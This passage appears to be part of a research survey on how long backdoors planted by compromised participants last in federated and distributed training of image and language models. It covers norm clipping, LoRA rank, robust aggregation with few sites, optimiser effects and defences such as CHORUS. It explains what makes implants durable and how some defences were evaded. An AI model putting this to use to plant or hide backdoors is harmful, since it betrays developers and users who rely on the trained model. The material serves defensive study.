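*Watch Out for the Lifespan* (Vuillod, Moëllic and Dutertre, 2025) is the most careful study of how long backdoors last under clipping. In its experiments, 100 workers, five of them compromised, fine-tuned an image model with 86 million weights, pretrained on a large collection of photographs. Each round, the server picked ten workers at random and clipped their updates to a length of 1. The workers trained either all the weights or a LoRA adapter, which is a small low-rank addition to the model. The attackers left after 200 rounds, and honest training continued to round 1,500. The table gives the number of rounds for which the ASR stayed above 60%.

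| Trained weights | Satellite images | Small photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 330 | 90 | 365 |
| Adapter of rank 32 | 767 | 200 | 699 |
| Adapter of rank 8 | 960 | 203 | 887 |
| Adapter of rank 2 | over 1,500 | 230 | 986 |

The 90-round lifetime makes sense only if the count starts when the attackers leave, because the attack itself lasted longer than that. However, the paper's formula appears to count from the start of training, which would make the lifetimes after the attack 200 rounds shorter. Either way, the lower the rank, the longer the backdoor lasted.

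This seems to conflict with the 15 backdoors in Llama, which were less persistent when researchers planted them through low-rank adapters. In the federated study, however, the honest workers could train only the same small adapter as the attackers. Late in training, the weights changed about 50 times less with a rank-2 adapter than with full-model training, so the honest workers overwrote less of the backdoor.

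The ranking reversed when the attack lasted only 30 rounds. Low-rank adapters learn more slowly, so when the attackers left, the backdoor had an ASR of only 83% at rank 2, compared with 92% at rank 32, and the rank-2 backdoor faded sooner. A small difference in ASR again came with a large difference in lifetime when the workers trained all the weights. Attacks of 40 and 100 rounds ended with ASRs of 93.5% and 99.8%, but the backdoor from the longer attack lasted more than three times as long.

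Vuillod and colleagues also varied the number of compromised workers, which tests more directly whether smaller contributions make the backdoor fade sooner. The number affected how quickly the backdoor formed but hardly affected how long it lasted. On satellite images, the fully trained model took 99 rounds to reach an ASR of 95% with two compromised workers and 29 rounds with five. The backdoor then lasted 369 rounds with two, 330 with five and 363 with ten.

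With adapters, fewer attackers did shorten the backdoor's life. At rank 2, two attackers needed 186 of their 200 rounds to reach 95%, which left only 14 rounds to strengthen the backdoor further. It lasted 589 rounds instead of more than 1,500. Apparently, a capped attacker must continue the attack well after the backdoor first works if it is to last.

The developer can shorten these lifetimes with little loss of accuracy. Vuillod and colleagues reset 1% of the adapter's weights to their starting values every five rounds, choosing different ones each time. The honest workers then had to retrain those weights, and the rank 2 model lost the backdoor within a few hundred rounds. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

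### Whether slow planting gives a longer life

Capped implants could be more dangerous than their size suggests if a gentle attack produces a more durable backdoor than an intense one. The evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues spread the same amount of poisoned data over 14 rounds instead of four, and the backdoor lasted longer. But the attackers also sent more enlarged updates, which could explain the difference.

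In a cleaner comparison, Zhang and colleagues had the attacker send 40 updates either in consecutive rounds or in every second round. Switching to every second round cut the backdoor's lifespan from 17 to 11 rounds for the ordinary attack and from 70 to 51 for Neurotoxin. The gaps gave honest workers time to undo some of the damage between updates.

*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) compared occasional and continuous attacks on a system that looks for crimes in surveillance video. Four agencies trained the system together, and one of them tried to make it overlook incidents in dim light. The paper tested both plain averaging and FedProx, a training method that discourages each worker from moving far from the shared model.

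| Attack | Highest ASR, plain averaging | Rounds until ASR settled below 25% | Highest ASR, FedProx | Rounds until ASR settled below 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional | 57% | 120 | 54% | 119 |
| Continuous | 77% | 82 | 73% | 136 |

Under plain averaging, the occasional attack gave a weaker backdoor that took longer to fade. Under FedProx, the order reversed. These results are averages, and under plain averaging the occasional attack's backdoor took between 55 and 250 rounds to fade, depending on an attack setting. A detector without the backdoor would presumably miss some incidents in dim light too, so part of an ASR near 25% may have nothing to do with the backdoor. The attacker also controlled one agency out of four, a much larger share than most capped attackers would have.

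Li, Bhagoji and colleagues showed more clearly that intense poisoning helps a backdoor last only up to a point. As they increased the share of poisoned training data, backdoors at first survived more rounds of fine-tuning. Beyond a certain share, which depended on the task and the attack, they survived fewer rounds and eventually none. Under their theory, removing a backdoor always takes more fine-tuning when more of the data is poisoned, so deep networks must violate at least one of the theory's assumptions.

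### Do honest updates select for durable implants?

One hypothesis, already suggested by gradient overlap, is that honest updates filter out backdoors that conflict with honest training. Any backdoor that works despite a norm bound would then already be compatible with that training, and should fade slowly after the attacker stops.

The filter has a large effect only after many rounds. Suppose the curvature model has one direction with a half-life of 100 rounds and another with a half-life of 1,000, and the attacker applies the same constant push to both. After 40 rounds, the weights have moved only 13% further in the second direction than in the first. After 10,000 rounds, they have moved ten times as far. In most federated experiments, the attack lasts a few hundred rounds at most, often with large updates or many attackers, so honest training can soon remove much of the backdoor. The short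 lifetimes in some of these experiments are therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis.

*SPA* (2025) offers some support. After three compromised workers attacked for 100 rounds, the backdoor's ASR stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds. The researchers attribute this to designing the backdoor to be compatible with what honest workers were teaching the model. If they are right, compatibility does make an implant last. But the test does not show that a cap would produce compatible implants by itself, because the researchers designed the attack to be compatible and the server had no defence.

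Vuillod's comparison of two and five attackers also fits the hypothesis, though only loosely. The backdoor that formed more slowly lasted 12% longer, but a strong filter should have made it last much longer than that.

### Safety training on different data

A second hypothesis is that this compatibility does not carry over to later safety training, because new data give the loss a new minimum and new curvatures. If an implant lies in a direction with a curvature of 0.0001 during pretraining and 0.1 during post-training, its half-life at a learning rate of 0.1 would fall from 69,000 steps to 69. With a post-training learning rate of 0.001, the half-life would be 6,900 steps, possibly longer than the whole of post-training. The new minimum could also lie farther in the implant's direction, in which case post-training would strengthen the implant.

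Li, Bhagoji and colleagues tested how gradual changes in training data affect backdoors in image classifiers. They poisoned 10% of the training data once, then fine-tuned the model up to 15 times on clean images that gradually changed, for example by rotating digits another four degrees each time. Larger changes and higher learning rates removed the backdoor sooner, but a constantly high rate also reduced accuracy on clean images. A schedule that raised the rate sharply and then lowered it removed most backdoors in a single round of fine-tuning, and accuracy was still 99% on digits and 91% on photographs after 15 rounds. This supports the second hypothesis, although rotating digits is a much smaller change than switching from web pages to safety training.

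The strongest evidence against it comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. In that paper, the model learned the backdoor from a few poisoned documents among much more clean text, much as a capped implant has to form among honest updates. Post-training then used clean and quite different data. The table shows how often the 4-billion-weight model issued the planted command at least once in 32 attempts when the poisoned documents were written in the more effective way.

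| Stage just completed | Trigger of ordinary text | Trigger of rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| Training on preferred answers | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Neither backdoor weakened much in the training that followed supervised fine-tuning. It is unclear how much they weakened during fine-tuning itself, because the model could not yet follow the test's format when pretraining ended. Counting a test as a success if any of 32 attempts works can also hide a decline. If the chance of success per attempt fell from 20% to 10%, the chance of at least one success would fall only from 99.9% to 96.6%.

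By contrast, clean fine-tuning weakened the coding agents' backdoors in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. The attacker had planted them in a separate stage after pretraining, with full control of every update. If honest training selected for the pretraining backdoor with the ordinary-text trigger, that could explain why it still worked so well after fine-tuning, and would suggest that its compatibility carries over to new data. But the two studies also used different triggers, tasks and measures of success, and neither limited the size of any worker's updates.

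## Whether the limits hold when a few sites train a language model

Most of the experiments on norm bounds and robust rules used small neural networks with dozens or hundreds of workers. A company that splits a language model's training between data centres might have four very powerful workers and a model with billions of weights. The strongest argument for simple limits is that an attacker could control only a tiny share of all phones. That argument does not apply here, because one compromised site in four is 25% of the workers and takes part in every step.

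### What changes with four sites

Per-worker clipping bounds an attacker's contribution for any number of workers, but the bound is proportional to the attacker's share. With a threshold of 1, one bad worker in 100 can contribute up to 0.01 to the average, and one bad site in four can contribute up to 0.25. In the earlier comparison with model organisms, an attacker with a 1% share needed 294,000 steps to match 2,940 steps of full control. An attacker with a 25% share would need 11,760.

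With four sites, some robust rules also become identical or lose their guarantees. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the other two. The median of four values is also the average of the middle two, so the two rules always give the same result. For example, if the sites send 1, 2, 4 and 9, both rules give 3. Krum scores each update by its distance to a single neighbour, so the two closest updates always tie and the choice between them is arbitrary. Krum's guarantee requires at least five sites.

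| Sites, one of them bad | Bad site's share | Krum | Smallest error any rule can guarantee, in honest spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | Undefined | 1.00 |
| 4 | 25% | Works, but without a guarantee | 0.71 |
| 5 | 20% | Guarantee possible | 0.58 |
| 10 | 10% | Guarantee possible | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1% | Guarantee possible | 0.10 |

The last column comes from the lower bound of Allouah, Gupta and colleagues. With only two sites, no aggregation rule can help, because the updates don't show which site is honest.

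Having few sites is less harmful than the table suggests, because the spread among honest gradients shrinks when fewer sites share the same batch. If four sites share a batch that 100 workers would otherwise have shared, each site averages 25 times as many examples, so its sampling noise is a fifth as large. The unavoidable error is then 0.71 × 0.2 = 0.14 of the spread among the 100 workers, not much more than the 0.10 for 100 workers. Worker momentum is also practical with four permanent sites, because they are easy to track.

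These advantages shrink if each site trains only on its own records, because larger batches do not remove lasting differences between sites. Clipping benefits less from large batches than the robust rules do, because its threshold has to be large enough for the whole honest update, not just the noise in it.

### Four aircraft operators

Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, tested a backdoor with only four participants, each representing an aircraft operator with records of 50 simulated engines. The operators jointly trained a network to predict how long an engine would last and to warn when it had 30 or fewer flight cycles left. One operator poisoned its data so that an unusual temperature reading would suppress the warning. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of imminent failures that the network missed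 when this reading was present.

The researchers repeated the test with six operators, and again with four operators whose engines ran under six flight conditions instead of one. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Rule | ASR, four operators | ASR, six operators | ASR, four operators, harder data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 94.9% | 45.8% | 99.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 49.8% | 18.2% | 92.6% |
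| Coordinate-wise median | 49.8% | 11.6% | 92.6% |
| Krum | 6.4% | 3.4% | 16.1% |

The trimmed mean and the median gave identical results with four operators and different ones with six, as expected from the arithmetic. Adding two honest operators halved the attack success rate under plain averaging, although individual runs varied widely. On normal readings, the backdoored network's typical error was 16.9 cycles, compared with 16.6 without an attack, so operators who checked only its accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

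Krum was the only rule that kept the ASR low in all three settings, but it made the network less accurate. Without an attack, the typical error under Krum was 18.7 cycles. Operators who trained alone had an average error of 17.9 cycles, so they apparently gained no accuracy from working together under Krum.

Mitra and colleagues also tried giving each operator its own output layers on top of shared ones. This did not protect the honest operators, whose networks had an average ASR of 63%, because the backdoor was in the shared layers. Applying Krum to the shared layers reduced the ASR to 2.8%.

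These figures are a poor guide to language models for several reasons. The network had 30,018 weights, so a 70-billion-weight model is more than two million times larger. Krum's guarantee did not cover the test, which had only four operators, and the attacker did not try to evade the defence. Mitra and colleagues do not claim that Krum would withstand an attacker who adapts to it. They cite an attack by Foroughi and colleagues that got past MultiKrum, the trimmed mean and FLAME with up to 97% success. They left clipping for future work and did not test whether the backdoor survived further training.

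### Where large runs clip

Developers of language models routinely clip gradients to keep training stable. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) used a threshold of 1.0 for models with up to 600 million weights. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) used 1.0 or 2.0, depending on the optimiser and the length of the run. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the last 1,000 gradient lengths, so clipping shortened roughly one gradient in twenty.

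These thresholds apply to the gradient of the whole network, which in ordinary data parallelism is the average of the machines' gradients. This is global clipping, so the clipping at 1.0 that a developer reports does not by itself limit what a compromised site can do.

These were research runs, and there is less public detail about how developers clip gradients when training the largest models. No published large run appears to use Krum, a median or a trimmed mean to combine updates. A company that owns all its machines may see little reason to use these rules, since they can reduce accuracy when there is no attack.

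### Why a short gradient can cause a large weight change

Even per-worker clipping would mean less in most language-model training than the earlier bounds suggest. Those bounds assumed plain gradient descent, in which a gradient half as long moves the weights half as far. Language models normally use an adaptive optimiser such as Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. For a weight w with combined gradient g, Adam computes

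m(new) = β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g

v(new) = β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · g²

w(new) = w − η · m(new) / (√v(new) + ε)

Here m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. The constants β₁ and β₂ are usually between 0.9 and 0.99, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient in the run were half as long, m and √v would both halve, and the weights would move just as far.

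Suppose honest gradients vary randomly around zero, with a typical size of 1 for weight A and 0.001 for weight B. A bad site adds 0.01 to the average gradient of one of these weights at every step.

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical honest gradient | 1 | 0.001 |
| Bad site's contribution | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average movement per step, plain gradient descent | 0.01η | 0.01η |
| Average movement per step, Adam | about 0.01η | about η |

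The contribution has the same length in both cases, but under Adam it moves weight B about a hundred times further than weight A. Doubling the contribution would hardly move B any faster, because √v would double as well. Adam therefore imposes its own limit on each weight's movement, roughly η per step under a steady push. But this limit applies per weight, not per worker, so one site can account for almost all the movement of a weight that honest data rarely use.

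Adam also amplifies the honest sites' corrections to such weights. Once the bad site stops, v falls back to the level set by the honest sites' gradients, and even small gradients from those sites can then move weight B quickly. The curvature model assumes plain gradient descent, so its half-lives could be much too long for some implants.

Muon, a newer optimiser, weakens the link further. It adds up recent gradients for each whole table of weights, then makes the result about equally strong in every independent direction. If the accumulated gradient has a strength of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, both end up at about 1, so a bad site that supplied only the weaker direction would determine about half of the step.

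*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used Muon for most of the model's weights. Its successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), rescaled each Muon update so that the update's entries had a root-mean-square size of 0.18. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the update therefore always has a length of 0.18 × 4,096, or about 737, before it is multiplied by the learning rate. Clipping the gradient beforehand cannot change this length, only how much each batch counts in the running total.

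### A large model trained by strangers

At least one large run limited each participant's influence. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-weight model over the internet, and anyone with suitable hardware could join. In each round, a participant took 30 AdamW steps on its own data and uploaded a compressed version of the total change to its weights. The system scaled these contributions relative to their median length before averaging them, so that nobody could dominate by sending an unusually long one. Earlier internet runs had relied on choosing the participants instead. INTELLECT-1, for example, trained a 10-billion-weight model on up to 14 approved nodes.

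The scaling in Covenant-72B resembles per-worker clipping, and the optimiser does not weaken its effect. Each participant applies AdamW before it sends anything, and the others simply add the average change to their weights. Limiting the length of a contribution therefore also limits how far it can move the model. Sites that communicate rarely may be easier to constrain than sites that exchange gradients at every step.

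Each participant still supplied a considerable share of the average, about 4% or more. The run used about 1.1 trillion tokens, and each contribution covered about 11.8 million, so there were roughly 93,000 contributions. Training lasted for more than 110,000 steps, or about 3,700 rounds, so each round had at most about 25 contributors on average.

By the earlier rough conversion, a participant with a 4% share of 110,000 steps would get the equivalent of 4,400 steps of full control, more than any of the 70-billion-weight model organisms received. The estimate ignores any counteracting effect of honest training and differences in batch size and learning rate, but it suggests that the cap alone would not have made an implant much weaker than the one in a model organism.

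As a second defence, a validator tested some contributions to the run on small batches of text, measured whether they lowered the loss, and used the scores to select each round's contributors. This should exclude participants who do no work or damage the model, but it may not exclude one who plants a backdoor, because a backdoor need not raise the loss on ordinary text. The benchmark scores that Lidin and colleagues report measure general ability, so they cannot show whether anybody planted a backdoor.

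### When each machine holds only some of the layers

Three experiments from 2026 involve malicious participants and language models with up to 8 billion weights, but none tests a limit on the size of updates. Two concern pipeline parallelism, in which each machine holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next machine. If only one machine holds a layer, robust aggregation cannot be used for that layer, because there are no other updates to average, trim or compare.

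Ersoy and colleagues planted their backdoor in this situation, and it still worked on more than 60% of dangerous requests after safety training. Before safety training, fine-tuning without an attack also made the model answer about 20% of such requests unsafely, so the backdoor may not account for the whole 60%. The attack hardly changed the loss on ordinary data, and the attacker's machine never received the prompts or answers as text. To limit how far such a machine can change its layers, the other participants would have to inspect its weights or keep a second copy of those layers.

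*SENTINEL* covers pipelines in which several machines hold copies of each group of layers. Trusted checkers between the groups compare each message, which contains either layer outputs or the gradients of the loss with respect to those outputs, with a running average of earlier ones. The checkers' thresholds therefore limit how unusual a message can be, but not how far the weights can move.

In the main tests, 128 workers trained a 600-million-weight Llama model, which was split into 16 groups of layers with eight copies of each. A quarter of the workers tried to disrupt training. Without the checks, the worst attacks raised the final loss from 3.8 to more than 10. With the checks, it stayed below 4.0 in every case. In a larger test, 176 workers trained a 4-billion-weight model. The checkers caught 69% of the malicious workers, and the final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack.

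The checks missed several milder manipulations entirely, but these did little harm to the loss. That is reassuring about sabotage but much less so about backdoors, which the paper treats as a separate threat and does not test.

One of its experiments uses robust aggregation in language-model pretraining. When the researchers combined the gradients from the eight copies with Krum or Bulyan instead of a plain average, the final loss rose from 3.83 to 3.87 with Krum and 3.88 with Bulyan, a small increase for a model of this size. But the experiment does not test whether these rules would stop a backdoor, because the malicious workers tampered only with messages between layers and not with the gradients that the rules combined. Three of the eight workers in each group were also malicious, whereas Krum's guarantee covers at most two out of eight and Bulyan's only one.

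Small groups also make *SENTINEL*'s assumption of an honest majority in every group less likely to hold. The paper gives a formula for how many malicious workers a system can contain if it assigns workers to groups at random. With 16 groups of 100 and a 1% risk of failure, the formula allows about 490 malicious workers out of 1,600, or 31%. With 16 groups of eight, the formula gives no assurance at that level of risk. Every group is certain to have an honest majority only if the whole system contains at most three malicious workers.

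### Sixteen organisations without a central server

The third experiment comes closest to a few organisations fine-tuning a language model together. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) simulated 16 participants, each of whom trained a LoRA adapter on its own data. In each of 24 rounds, every participant averaged its adapter with those of three neighbours, so each adapter made up a quarter of the average. One malicious participant trained its adapter to refuse any request that contained a trigger word.

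Without a defence, the backdoor spread to participants who had never seen a poisoned example. The ASR among the attacker's neighbours averaged 48 to 63% across two datasets and two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights. In the setting the researchers followed round by round, the ASR stayed near the normal refusal rate for about ten rounds and then climbed above 50%, so a test halfway through training could easily have missed the backdoor.

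The researchers' defence, CHORUS, judges an adapter by its behaviour. Each recipient gives the adapter prompts that include an example of a refusal and counts how often it copies the example. A backdoored adapter does so much more readily than a clean one. Recipients of the same adapter share their scores and vote. A second test checks for a refusal that the adapter seems to have memorised, and an adapter that fails either test is rejected.

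CHORUS cut the neighbours' attack success rate to at most 2.2%, within 0.6 percentage points of the rate under a defence that was given the attacker's identity. It rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters, but training took three to four times as long. An attacker who knew the first test and trained against it eventually passed it, but the second test still detected the attacker's adapter.

For comparison, Biswas and colleagues adapted AlignIns, a detector that flags updates whose signs or direction differ from the rest. It rejected 34 to 37% of honest adapters and, in the worst setting, missed a quarter of the attacker's. Its cutoff of one standard deviation from the median is part of the problem. In any group, the value furthest from the median is at least that far away, so AlignIns rejects at least one adapter in almost every round, even if every site is honest.

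Checks that compare updates may also work less well with few participants. The evidence is direct but limited to a replay of one run, in which AlignIns compared signs across either four adapters or all 16. In the later rounds, it flagged the attacker's adapter for only one of the attacker's three neighbours when it compared four, and for all three when it compared 16. CHORUS avoids this problem because each recipient can test an adapter without comparing it with the others it receives.

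AlignIns normally also clips the updates it accepts to their median length, but Biswas and colleagues left this step out, and CHORUS has no length limit either. It is therefore unclear how much clipping alone would have weakened the backdoor. CHORUS also checks specifically for refusals, so a backdoor that made the model write insecure code, for example, would require different tests.
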